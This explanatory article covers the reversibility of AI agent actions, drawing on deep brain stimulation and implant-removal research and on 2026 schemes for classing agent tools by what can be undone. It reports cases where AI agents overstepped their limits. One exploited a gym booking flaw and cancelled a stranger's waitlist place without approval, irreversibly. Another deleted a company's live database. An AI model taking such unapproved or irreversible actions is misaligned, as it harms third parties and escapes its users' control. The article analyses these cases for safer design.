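# Designing AI interventions so that the people affected can later reverse them

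## What it means to reverse an intervention

In the design of AI systems, reversibility concerns whether people can undo what a system has done to them. It became a practical matter when companies and individuals began using AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like edit files, send messages and move money. An agent's action, or a decision someone bases on an AI system's output, can change a person's bookings, records, payments, access rights or home, often without that person having given the instruction. Any such change is an intervention. Work on how to undo interventions draws on medicine, where surgeons remove implants that patients no longer want, on the economics of keeping choices open, and on computer science, where backups and undo commands have long been used.

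A small case from Australia in 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties of reversing an intervention. A man whom the press identified as Andrew asked his AI assistant, the agent software OpenClaw running Anthropic's model Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) recounts what happened next. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, the booking system accepted the cancellation without checking who had sent it, and Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. According to Cyber Daily, the agent replied that the person would have to rejoin the list, "which would put them at the back".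 The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, issued a notice describing the removal as something the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse (ASD, 2026).

### Who is asking

Andrew was the user, the person who gives the instruction. The stranger at the top of the list was the affected person, someone whose life or surroundings an intervention changes, whether or not they use the system. There is usually also a deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to work and decides what it may do. Andrew ran his own assistant, so no separate organisation filled that role. The gym also mattered because it owned the list.

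Whether the removal could be undone depended on who tried. Andrew could not undo it through his agent. The gym could presumably have typed the name back in at the top. The removed customer could only rejoin at the back, and only after noticing that the place was gone.

American Airlines' AURA software has an obvious deployer but no user. It predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them before they do. Elliott (2026) reports in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* that the media consultant Beverly Hallberg found in August 2026 that the airline had changed her flights. She spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning to get her original booking back, and succeeded. From the airline's point of view, the change is easy to reverse and worthwhile. By American's own figures, which Elliott reports, customers now reach their final destinations with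 delays that are on average a quarter shorter than in 2023. Hallberg, however, could reverse the change only because she noticed it in time and was free to call.

Sometimes even the deployer does not know whether an intervention can be reversed. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its cloud host, Railway, first said that neither the database nor any backup was recoverable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Within days Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps disaster backups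 off-site. PocketOS therefore had good reason to think the loss was final while Railway could still reverse it. The renters affected were in an even worse position to know. TechRound describes renters who arrived to collect cars and found that staff could not match them with a booking.

### Stopping, restoring, offsetting and paying

People use the word "undo" for several different acts, and a deployer that promises one of them may deliver another.

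*Stopping* means ending an intervention without removing the effects it has already had. If Andrew had shut down his agent as soon as he read its message, the stranger would still have been off the list. Stopping is often the easiest option to offer, but it may change nothing for the affected person.

*Restoration* returns a particular thing to its state before the intervention, as when Railway restored the PocketOS database. The records came back, but only after an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and nobody could undo the disruption to the renters' weekend. A claim that a system's actions are restorable should therefore specify what can be restored, such as records or a person's place in a queue.

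A *compensating action* offsets the effect of an earlier action without restoring the previous state. Suppose a shop's agent mistakenly charges a customer twice and then issues a refund. The refund returns the extra money, but both charges stay on the statement. If the second charge overdrew the account, the bank's fee also remains until someone deals with it separately.

*Redress* is money or services that a person receives for harm nobody can undo. American law on overbooked flights provides an example. According to Elliott, if an airline turns away a passenger with a confirmed reservation from an oversold flight, the passenger can claim at least 200 percent of the fare, capped at $1,075, for arriving one or two hours late, and 400 percent, capped at $2,150, for arriving later than that. The money can't restore an event the passenger missed, such as a wedding. The rules also don't cover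 passengers like Hallberg, who kept flying, so the airline owed her nothing for the time she spent on the phone.

### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Doctors and ethicists have debated what makes a change reversible, using deep brain stimulation as their test case. Surgeons place electrodes in a chosen area of the brain and connect them to a generator under the skin. *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* explains that the generator delivers a current that clinicians can adjust to the patient or switch off. Doctors use the treatment widely for Parkinson's disease and experimentally for severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia. The alternative is lesioning, in which surgeons destroy a small piece of brain tissue.

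In *No going back?*, the ethicist Jonathan Pugh (2019) examined the common claim that stimulation is preferable because it is reversible. The claim mattered because nobody had then published a study comparing the two treatments for psychiatric disorders, so the choice between them had to be based on something other than proven effectiveness. Critics led by Devan Stahl had also argued that stimulation is less reversible than its supporters suppose, and that its psychiatric uses should have the same legal safeguards as other brain surgery for mental illness.

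Pugh finds that two claims have been combined. The descriptive claim is that deep brain stimulation has reversible effects. The evaluative claim is that the reversibility of those effects makes it morally preferable to lesioning, other things being equal. Someone can accept the descriptive claim but doubt the evaluative one.

Pugh's descriptive account begins with permanence. A change from state S1 to state S2 at time *t* is permanent if and only if S2 holds after *t* and it is impossible to return to S1. A single effect is either permanent or not. But a whole procedure has many effects, some permanent and some not, so it is reversible *to a degree*, which depends on how many of its effects are reversible and how much those effects matter. Pugh sets aside the trivial sense in which every operation is permanent because it will always be true that the patient had it. He is concerned with whether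 a state of affairs can still change in the future.

He then distinguishes a change that is only temporary from one that someone can end. A common cold is reversible in the weak sense that it is not permanent, but the person who has it can exert little control over when it goes. *Full-blooded reversibility* also requires someone to be able to control, at least to some extent, when and whether the old state or the new one holds. The effects of deep brain stimulation that depend on the current meet this requirement, because the patient can have the current turned off and later turned on again.

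The same distinction applies to AI systems, but it also matters who can reverse the change. If a bank's fraud software freezes an account for thirty days and the freeze then lapses, the change has worn off by itself, as a cold does. If the customer can lift the freeze with a phone call, the change is reversible in the full sense. If only the bank can lift it and the bank does not answer the phone, the change is reversible, but not by the person who needs it reversed. In medicine, the gap between the person affected and those who can reverse the intervention is usually narrow, because the patient's own clinical team can do it. The gap can be very wide for an affected person who is not even a customer of the deployer, and "reversible" on the deployer's data sheet may then mean little.

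Critics of the descriptive claim pointed out that putting in the electrodes can itself damage tissue. Post-mortem studies of patients with movement disorders have found small amounts of damage around the leads, including scarring. Some effects also outlast the stimulation. Diana Ruge and colleagues studied patients with movement disorders who kept some of the benefit when stimulation stopped after more than four and a half years, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. Two patients treated for chronic pain developed epilepsy. Jennifer Mundale noted that doctors lack the long-term data to know how much else persists.

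Pugh concedes that deep brain stimulation is not wholly reversible and that its advocates have talked too loosely. Such loose claims are easy to find in clinical writing. The review *Deep brain stimulation, lesioning, focused ultrasound*, for instance, says that surgeons can remove the device without causing any permanent neurological damage. But Pugh thinks the critics have refuted a claim that nobody needs to defend. Minor surgery that leaves a scar and the amputation of a limb both have permanent effects, yet no one would judge them alike for that reason. It is more useful to ask how serious the irreversible effects of deep brain stimulation are, and whether they are as serious as those of lesioning.

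He argues that much of it matters little. The lasting effect that Ruge and colleagues reported is a benefit, and it seems to need years of stimulation, since an earlier study found no such persistence after six months. Patients therefore have a long time to stop before it sets in. There is little evidence that the tissue damage harms patients' well-being. Some effects of inserting the electrodes fade soon after surgery, but these are temporary rather than fully reversible, because nobody can switch them off.

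This seems right, and it gives a better test than simply asking whether an intervention is reversible. It is less convincing about effects nobody has measured. Pugh acknowledges that a lack of evidence for such effects does not show they are absent, but he does not return to the two epilepsy cases, which are harder to treat as minor. A deployer with a new kind of agent faces much the same problem, since it can weigh the lasting effects it knows about but has to guess at the others.

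The evaluative claim rests mostly on control. For well-being alone, reversibility is not always better, since a permanent harm is worse than a passing one but a permanent cure is better than a benefit that depends on maintaining a device. Full-blooded reversibility also lets patients find out what a treatment is like for them before they commit to it. Pugh's example is a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation relieved his movement problems but made him too manic to make competent decisions. With the current off, he was competent again but too disabled to live outside a nursing home. Because doctors could switch the current off, he could decide for himself, with experience of both states. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric ward. A lesion would not have let him make that choice, though whether doctors should always follow such a choice is a harder question.

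### Why implants are a useful comparison, and where it fails

An implant is a lasting change that experts make to someone's life without knowing quite how it will turn out for that person. The same is true of much of what deployers now do with AI systems. Medicine also has a record of people who wanted the change reversed and of what happened when they tried, which AI interventions mostly lack so far.

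The comparison is most useful for showing that removal is itself an intervention. Pugh, Tan, Aziz and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *The Moral Obligation to Prioritize Research Into Deep Brain Stimulation* that a patient who gives up deep brain stimulation must either have another brain operation or keep a dormant device in the body. Turning off the current stops the stimulation, while explantation, the surgical removal of all or part of the device, comes closer to restoring the patient's earlier condition but has its own risks.

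*Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* (Real, Plans and colleagues, 2016) describes a young man with extremely severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. His first implant barely helped, lowering his score on the standard symptom scale only from 38 to 35. Surgeons removed the electrodes in March 2011, and his symptom ratings were back at their earlier level before the second operation in April. New electrodes in a different spot brought the score down to 26 after sixteen weeks. Real and colleagues conclude that the ability to remove and reimplant should count as part of the treatment's reversibility, while noting that a second operation carries risks. The return to the earlier ratings is weak evidence of restoration, because the first implant had done so little that there was hardly anything to reverse. The case shows more clearly that removal can leave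 another treatment possible.

Undoing an AI intervention can also undo work that people did after it. If an engineer restores last week's backup, for example, people lose whatever they have entered since then, unless someone has saved it elsewhere.

The comparison fails first on consent, because surgeons usually ask before they implant anything. Pugh notes that valid consent is hard to get from desperate psychiatric patients when doctors themselves know little about the risks, but those patients are at least asked. Nobody asked the gym customer, and Hallberg learned of her new itinerary after the fact. Arguments about what a patient should put up with after agreeing to a risk of lasting effects do not automatically apply to someone who never had the chance to refuse.

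An implant also belongs to one patient, whereas the single command behind the PocketOS deletion affected the company, the rental firms that used its software and the renters at the counter. Where several people share a system, reversing an intervention for one of them can be a new intervention for another. If the gym had put the stranger back in first place, for example, Andrew would have dropped from third to fourth. He would have had little reason to complain, but someone further down the list who had moved up innocently might object.

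Finally, software can be copied, unlike a brain, so the state before some AI interventions can be restored. For example, an engineer can save a database before an agent changes it and put the saved version back afterwards. But copying can also make reversal harder. If an agent has already sent a mistaken record to a credit agency and two insurers, correcting the deployer's own copy won't correct the other three.

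## What implant removal shows about reversal in practice

Surgeons have been removing implants for decades, but researchers have studied why devices fail much more than how people live without them. As a result, the evidence is fairly good on why surgeons remove devices but limited on what patients regain afterward.

### Why surgeons take neural devices out

In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues reviewed 100 publications relevant to removing devices from the brain or spinal cord. In September 2023 they searched eight databases, from PubMed to the Philosopher's Index. They kept peer-reviewed work on devices that stimulate nerve tissue or read its signals, but excluded reports on four or fewer patients. Of the 100 publications, 77 were medical and 20 were ethical analyses. Two-thirds concerned deep brain stimulation,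 and 17 concerned spinal cord stimulators, which send current to the spinal cord to relieve chronic pain. Seven concerned brain-computer interfaces, which pick up brain signals so that a computer can use them.

In 83 of the publications, surgeons removed all or part of a device because of medical complications. Infection was the most common complication, appearing in 67. Hardware faults such as broken leads and dead batteries appeared in 44 publications, and lack of benefit in 26.

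These are counts of publications, not patients. A paper in which one patient out of hundreds had an infection adds as much to the 83 as a paper in which half of them did. Counting patients can give a different order. *Long-term explantation risk in patients with chronic pain* (Gatzinsky, Brink and colleagues, 2024) covers the records of 96 people in Gothenburg who had their pain stimulators removed. Infection accounted for eight of the removals and fading pain relief for 53. The reasons reported also vary with the type of device. In the review, lack of benefit came up in 12 of the 17 publications on spinal cord stimulators and 12 of the 66 on deep brain stimulation.

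"Lack of benefit" also covers some successes. In five of the publications, patients gave up a spinal cord stimulator because their pain had gone, and in one on Tourette syndrome, patients gave up their implants because their tics had gone. The category can therefore include both people who no longer need a device and people it never helped.

The word "explantation" is no more precise. Only three of the 100 publications defined it. In 44 of the 100, it did not always mean permanent removal, because it or related terms were also used for repairs, battery changes and operations to put in a new system. A count of explantations can therefore include patients who needed a new battery as well as patients who wanted the device gone for good.

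Vooijs and colleagues remark that the views of the people with the implants rarely appear. They cite two publications that list a patient's wish as a reason for removal. They may have missed a few more by leaving out small case reports, because a patient's own account fits more easily into a case report than into a surgical table. Even when surgeons record a request, they may not record the reason for it. *Risk Factors Associated with Spinal Cord Stimulation Failure* (2026), a study of 108 patients in Montreal, lists "patient request" among the reasons for six of 25 removals, but not why the patients asked. Another 12 patients had too little pain relief and wanted the device out but still had it at their latest assessment, so a count of completed removals would not include them.

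### Psychiatric conditions and removal

One finding in the review concerns the patients rather than their hardware. *The Association of Psychiatric Comorbidities With Short-Term and Long-Term Outcomes* (Beletsky, Liu and Alexander, 2023) reports that surgeons removed the spinal cord stimulators of 14.7 percent of patients with a psychiatric condition, compared with 8.8 percent of patients without one. The odds of removal were 4.25 times as high for patients with five such conditions as for patients with none, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 16.1, so the real difference could be slight or very large.

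Beletsky and colleagues found an association between psychiatric conditions and implant removal, which doesn't establish that anxious or depressed patients give up too soon or that surgeons should not offer them implants. They found similar associations with complications, repeat operations and readmissions, so some of the extra removals may have had ordinary surgical causes. Severe pain may also both cause depression and be harder to treat, in which case the depression would be a sign of the problem and not its source. The figures don't show who proposed the removals, and about 85 percent of the patients with psychiatric conditions did not have their implants removed.

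A second study has the same weakness. According to Mayfield Clinic's *When a Spinal Cord Stimulator Fails*, patients with depression and anxiety were more likely to have the device removed within a year than after a year. The study also compares only early removals with late ones, so it cannot show whether depression makes removal more likely at all. Both studies cover only spinal cord stimulators, and Vooijs and colleagues warn against extending the result to other implants.

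### How often removal happens

The Gothenburg study is the most useful on how often implants are removed because it covers all 400 patients who received a permanent pain stimulator at one hospital between 2012 and 2022. By the end of 2023, surgeons had removed 96 of the devices, or 24 percent. Many patients had had theirs for only a few years, so Gatzinsky and colleagues adjusted for that and estimated the risk of removal as 17 percent by three years, 23 percent by five and 38 percent by ten. All of the patients had tried stimulation for two or three weeks before getting the permanent device, so a short trial evidently does not show who will want to keep it.

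*Long-term safety of spinal cord stimulation systems in a prospective, global registry* (2023) reports that surgeons removed 98 of 1,289 devices over three years, or 7.6 percent, less than half the Swedish risk. Part of the gap seems to come from how the rate was calculated. The registry's annual removal rate was 3.5 percent, which would come to about 10 percent over three years, so presumably many participants were lost to follow-up before the three years were up. Gatzinsky and colleagues caution against dividing removals by implants in this way, and add that published rates also vary with which reasons for removal are counted and with manufacturers' involvement in the research.

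Other recent figures are closer to the Swedish ones. In the Montreal study, surgeons had removed 23 percent of the devices. In *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up* (2026), the figure was 44 of 155, or 28 percent, after an average of about six years. *Spinal Cord Stimulation Explantation and Chronic Pain* (2025), a systematic review, reports removal rates of up to 38 percent. It also reports that most removals happen in the first year, which is hard to reconcile with the median times to removal of 26 months in Gothenburg and seven years in Montreal.

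Removal rates for deep brain stimulation are harder to determine because authors tend to count removals together with repairs. *Lesioning Through a Directional Deep Brain Stimulation Lead in the Subthalamic Nucleus* cites an estimate that surgeons revise or remove 15 to 34 percent of leads over a lifetime. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain*, which covers 2002 to 2019, reports that hospital admissions for revision or removal rose from 82 in the first six years to 284 in the last six. Three of the 497 patients admitted over the whole period died in hospital. Neither source separates patients who wanted the device removed from those who wanted it repaired.

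Breast implants are the main case in which patients have driven an increase in removals. Many ask for removal because they suspect breast implant illness, a loose collection of symptoms such as fatigue, joint pain and hair loss for which doctors have no agreed diagnostic test. *The Occurrence of Health Symptoms in General Practice* (Lieffering, Mureau and colleagues, 2025) reports that removals worldwide rose by 40.2 percent between 2019 and 2023, although the source it cites is a national databank. Whether the figure is worldwide or national, it measures growth in the number of operations and doesn't show what share of women with implants eventually have them removed.

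### How patients fare afterwards

There is little evidence on how patients fare after pain stimulators are removed. Gatzinsky and colleagues recorded when and why each device was removed, but not how much pain the patients had a year later. Research on breast implants does cover how patients felt after removal, and the results initially appear very good. Ferreira, Barros and Marques (2025), in *Breast Implant Illness*, pooled the studies that counted improved patients and found that 879 of 1,073 women, or 81.9 percent, felt better after removal.

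Results in the individual studies, however, ranged from 27.5 to 100 percent, and only seven of the 33 studies in the review were prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled the women first and then followed them. Most of this literature compares the same women before and after surgery. These women believed that their implants were making them ill, chose to have them removed, and then told researchers how they felt, sometimes in a questionnaire from the clinic that had operated. In *Results of a patient survey using an online questionnaire after implant removal*, Tanzella, Ueberreiter and colleagues (2024) surveyed one clinic's own patients, found that symptoms had eased, and concluded that a causal link with removal "is to be presumed". Without a comparison group, there are no good grounds for presuming that link.

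Short follow-up may also inflate the results. Cuenca-Pardo, Ramos-Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Breast implant explantation and capsulectomy in symptomatic patients*, found that 65 percent of the studies with the best results had followed patients for an average of only 3.4 months. Studies that ran for more than a year reported somewhat smaller improvements. This pattern is only suggestive, because Cuenca-Pardo and colleagues applied the scale behind the comparison after the fact to other people's descriptions.

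Lieffering and colleagues compared three groups of women by linking the Dutch register of breast implant operations to family doctors' records. One group had their cosmetic implants removed, another had them replaced, nearly always with new silicone ones, and a third had no record of implants. They looked at 13 kinds of symptom in the year before and the year after surgery. Doctors recorded the symptoms in routine consultations, so nobody had prompted the women to think about their implants.

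| Group | Any symptom, year before | Any symptom, year after | Three or more, year before | Three or more, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants removed (217 women) | 63.6% | 56.7% | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Implants replaced (228 women) | 65.4% | 57.5% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| No implants (433 women) | 42.7% | 43.4% | 5.5% | 4.4% |

Women who had their implants removed improved (first row), but women who got new implants improved about as much (second row). The study therefore can't simply be counted as another success for removal. Although the fall in women with three or more symptoms was statistically significant only after removal, Lieffering and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two groups directly. The numbers are also small. Of the 29 women who had three or more symptoms before removal, 19 no longer did a year later, but six others had reached that level by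 then.

Lieffering and colleagues suggest that patients' expectations may explain part of the improvement in both groups, and that a better cosmetic result may have helped women whose implants were replaced. Women may also seek surgery in an unusually bad year and then have a more normal one. These results do not show that removal is useless for women whose implants are making them ill. Surgeons recorded breast implant illness as a reason for only 37 of the 217 removals, too few to analyse separately. The reason was unknown in 56 cases, about a quarter.

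After removal, the women still had more symptoms than women without implants. The study can't establish whether this difference reflects lasting damage, because its records start a year before removal and the typical woman had received her implants more than 15 years earlier. Judging whether removal restored the women's health would require knowing how healthy they were before the first operation.

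### What removal fails to restore

Even a successful removal leaves changed tissue behind. The body encloses a spinal electrode in scar tissue, and the membrane under it usually grows thin and can tear when the surgeon takes the electrode out. Kuparinen, Haji Omar and colleagues (2023), in *Explantation and Simultaneous Explantation-Reimplantation of Spinal Cord Stimulation Paddle Electrodes*, reviewed 131 such operations on 106 patients in Helsinki. Complications followed 24 of the operations (18.3 percent). Five operations led to major complications, including two cases in which the patient's legs grew progressively weaker within hours. No patient had a permanent neurological deficit, but three developed chronic pain at the incision. Kuparinen and colleagues conclude that the treatment is reversible and the risk acceptable, which seems fair for most of these patients.

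Removal seems riskier for patients who have it repeatedly. Complications followed 15.1 percent of first removals and 17.6 percent of second ones, but five of the eight third, fourth or fifth removals. Kuparinen and colleagues suspect that a build-up of scar tissue is the cause, which is plausible, but those eight operations involved only four people, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

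Despite scarring, a patient who has one implant removed can often receive another. In Gothenburg, 24 of the 96 patients received a new device, and one of the Helsinki patients still benefits from stimulation after five removals. Removal ended the treatment for the other 72 Gothenburg patients. Neither study counts patients who wanted a new implant but whom surgeons turned down, so they don't show how often removal prevents a patient from getting another.

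Patients who have a deep brain stimulator removed because of infection lose access to stimulation at least temporarily. Surgeons normally wait between six weeks and three months before implanting a new one, according to *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (2024), part of the German Society of Neurology's guideline on Parkinson's disease. Some patients cannot safely wait that long. Within hours or days of losing stimulation, they become rigid and almost unable to move, they develop a fever, and their bodies struggle to regulate functions such as blood pressure. Extra medication often does little, and the most effective treatment is to restart stimulation.

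The guideline describes one centre's records of 434 patients. Surgeons there had temporarily removed parts of the system from 15 of them because of infection. Twelve managed at home while they waited for the parts to be replaced, although their movement was much worse. The other three needed intensive care, and two of them died. In a separate series of five patients in this state, surgeons implanted a new device after an average of 23 days, and all five survived and were living independently a year later.

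Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, give a milder picture, though they studied stopping treatment rather than removing an implant. Of their 210 patients, 28 had a battery run out, and for most of those, movement became only temporarily worse. Three needed intensive care, which the paper reports as 1.4 percent of the whole cohort, but the rate among patients whose battery ran out was about 11 percent. Three patients are too few for a firm estimate in either study, and the German guideline calls the evidence weak.

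These crises matter for reversal because all of these patients had once lived without a stimulator, but years later they could not safely do so again. Parkinson's disease progresses in the meantime, and some researchers think that the brain comes to depend on the current. The guideline lists more than five years of stimulation among the risk factors. Pugh's reassurance that patients have years in which to stop does not cover this harm, since stopping may be most dangerous for those who have used the device longest.

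The psychological effects of removal are the least studied. Vooijs and colleagues found no publication that systematically assessed patients' mental health before and after removal. They found only scattered accounts, such as one of a woman in the NeuroVista epilepsy trial who was confused and anxious after her implant was removed.

### What ethics committees ask beforehand

Research ethics committees have to approve a trial before anyone receives an implant, so they are the obvious people to raise removal early. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked Dutch committees whether they had done so. They found 78 suitable trial protocols in the national register and wrote to the 11 committees responsible. Three agreed to answer, covering 29 protocols. The committees' secretaries answered from their files, and Bassil and Jongsma did not see the original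 protocols or the minutes.

The committees had discussed removal for eight of the 29 protocols but not for 20, and the question did not apply to the remaining one. They had considered care after the trial for 13 protocols and the division of responsibilities for 18. They had discussed psychological harm for eight protocols, but their concern was with implanting the device, for instance the stress of surgery while awake, and not with losing it.

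The committees regarded deep brain stimulators and spinal cord stimulators as standard care, so when they didn't mention removal, it was sometimes because they assumed that ordinary hospital services would look after patients after the trial. They did raise removal in both trials of brain-computer interfaces, which are still experimental. This is understandable, but it means that committees ask least about established devices, even though more than a third of patients in Gothenburg can expect to lose one within ten years.

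When committees did ask, the answers varied. In one deep brain stimulation trial, the researchers replied that removal was possible but switching the device off would be more convenient. One committee objected to a plan to remove an implant after a year, arguing that people who benefited should be able to keep it. In one of the brain-computer interface trials, participants learned their options in advance: full removal, partial removal, continued use with maintenance, or leaving the device in place but switched off. In one spinal cord stimulator trial, participants learned their options only after the trial ended.

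Eight of the 11 committees declined to take part, mainly because they lacked resources or saw legal obstacles. The study is still good evidence that committees can approve implant trials without discussing removal. But the three that answered may be more or less careful than the rest, so the study is a poor guide to how often this happens across the Netherlands.

### Lessons for the design of AI interventions

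None of these studies concerns AI systems. What follows is inference from them, and it is stronger in some places than in others.

Most directly, the implant evidence suggests that a deployer should ask about removal before it installs anything. The four options from the Dutch trial translate quite directly to AI. Suppose a housing association wants an AI agent to take over its repair requests. It can decide in advance whether tenants may opt out altogether, opt out for some kinds of request, or have the agent switched off while their records stay in the system. It should also ask what tenants would go back to. If the association has dismissed its telephone staff by then, switching the agent off leaves tenants worse off than before it arrived, much as a Parkinson's patient can be worse off with the current off than before the implant. The comparison is loose, since nobody has measured how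 quickly people or organisations come to depend on such agents, but it is still a reason to ask again every year what tenants would go back to.

Deployers should also record why people want out, in their own words where possible. "User request" in a software log, like "patient request" in a surgical one, doesn't give the reason. Without it, a reader can't distinguish a tenant who leaves because the repairs are finished from one who leaves with a complaint, such as that the agent keeps sending plumbers to the wrong flat. The record needs to include people who were refused or gave up, like the 12 patients in Montreal who wanted their stimulators out and still had them. It should also cover affected people who never used the system, because they are the least likely to find the form for asking to leave.

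Finding out how people are afterwards takes more planning, because the first measurement has to come before the intervention. *A Prospective Observational Clinical Cohort of Women with Suspected Breast Implant Illness* (Spit, Azahaf and colleagues, 2024) describes a schedule a deployer could borrow, with questionnaires at the first visit, at six months, and after one, two and five years. Even that schedule starts only once the women suspect their implants are making them ill. The Dutch replacement group suggests also comparing people whose agent the association adjusted with people whose agent it removed. If both groups end up equally satisfied, removal may not be what helped.

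A deployer should never assume that removing a system will restore the people it affected to their earlier situation. An engineer can establish in an afternoon that the system can be switched off, but checking whether people have been restored means comparing their situation now with a record of their situation before the system was introduced.

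## Sorting actions by what can be restored

Surgeons and patients often can't tell what removal will restore until they try it, but the designer of an AI agent can review in advance the list of tools it acts through. For each tool, the designer can consider what it would change and whether anyone could undo the change, and then decide whether the agent may use it without asking permission.

Several research groups published schemes in 2026 for sorting actions by what can be restored. They agree that reading a file needs no undo and that deleting the only copy of data can't be undone. But they disagree about how to classify an action as ordinary as sending an email, and they pay little attention to whether the affected person can get a reversal or only the deployer can carry one out.

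### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five Reversibility Classes in *Can You Undo It?*. Each class describes what a single use of a tool would do if the tool worked as intended. Most of the examples below come from the tools they tested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
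| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Saving a set of changes in Git, a system that keeps old versions of files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that reaches a state the actor accepts as equivalent | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again although a trace may remain | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
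| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the selection of changes that a programmer was about to save in Git | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Overwriting database rows without a copy of the old values | Never without explicit authorisation |

R1 sets the strictest conditions for recovery. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must already be able to restore that state without help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. In the Australian gym case, the booking system may well have recorded who was first on the waiting list, but Andrew's agent had no way to put the name back, so the action did not meet the second condition.

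The third condition is why disclosure can never be undone, because restoring a backup does not change what a reader now knows. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and they do not let a deployer justify a lower class. But a change that triggers a notification only as a side effect is classed as if it had sent no notification. Suppose an agent moves a hospital appointment in a shared calendar and the calendar emails everyone invited. The agent can move the appointment back, but colleagues have now read the name of the clinic. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between deliberate delivery and side effects needs clearer guidance, and it may be the most important boundary in the scheme for affected people.

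As a precaution, the scheme gives a tool with several effects the class of its worst effect and treats an unrecognised tool as R4. A deployer can lower some actions to R1 by saving a copy beforehand, but if the copying fails, the action returns to its original class.

The class can also determine how an agent carries out an action. *CASEL* (2026) allows an agent to try a reversible change in an isolated copy of the system, but never an irreversible one. Human approval is an option for compensable and irreversible actions. But the class does not measure how much harm an action does. An agent that locks someone out of their email for an hour during a family emergency can fully restore access, but the lockout may already have done harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats reversibility as one of three risk factors, alongside the stakes and what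 the agent's design enables it to do.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They rated 333 of the tools R0 (changes nothing). Of the other 203, they rated 115 R4 (irreversible) and only 31 R1 (exactly restorable). If these ratings are roughly right, an agent that changes something will more often do something irreversible than something it can exactly restore. But the ratings are drafts that the researchers made with AI assistance, and they don't show how often agents use each tool.

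Many of these tools already carry simpler labels. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker state whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a label is missing, software should assume the riskier answer. It should also distrust labels from unknown servers, since a server's owner can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Even accurate labels don't state how to undo an action or who can undo it.

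Waghmare and Sufi translated these standard labels into their own classes and compared the results with the registry's ratings for 481 tools. The two agreed on 363 and differed on 118. The standard labels were stricter for 85 of those and more lenient for 33, and they marked as read-only ten tools that the registry rated irreversible. Some of the disagreement was inevitable, because no combination of the standard labels translates into R2. If agents had to ask before any action rated R2 or above, the choice of labels would change whether they asked for 61 tools. For 20 of those, an agent relying on the standard labels would go ahead without asking when the registry's rating required it to ask.

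To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools and rated all but two, which lacked evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. This comparison can't show which set of labels is right. The match rate of about half also doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed.

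The review's ratings matched the registry's for 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, but for only one of the 31 tools that the registry rated restorable (R1). Of the other 30, the review rated 15 as R2, ten as R3 and five as R4. Some of these differences came from different assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and whether outsiders have seen the change. A mistaken R1 rating is especially risky because the suggested policy lets an agent take R1 actions first and notify people later, so deployers should test whether actions rated "restorable" can be reversed.

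### What happened when the researchers ran the undo

Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these claims. In one set of trials, an agent edited a text file, and in some of them a colleague then edited the same file. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

The simplest method was to restore a saved copy of the whole file. This worked whenever nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, but it erased the colleague's work in all eight trials where the colleague had changed it. The second method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the decision to a person. The third compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

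A database trial produced a less visible loss. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This destroyed the other person's work, but a test that checked only whether the database had returned to its earlier state would have passed, because it matched that state exactly. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest saved change removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

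The same action can also be recoverable in one setting but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsent text and then reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A designer who puts "close tab" in a single class will therefore be wrong for some users. The researchers chose all these trials to probe particular weak points, so the results show that such failures happen but not how often.

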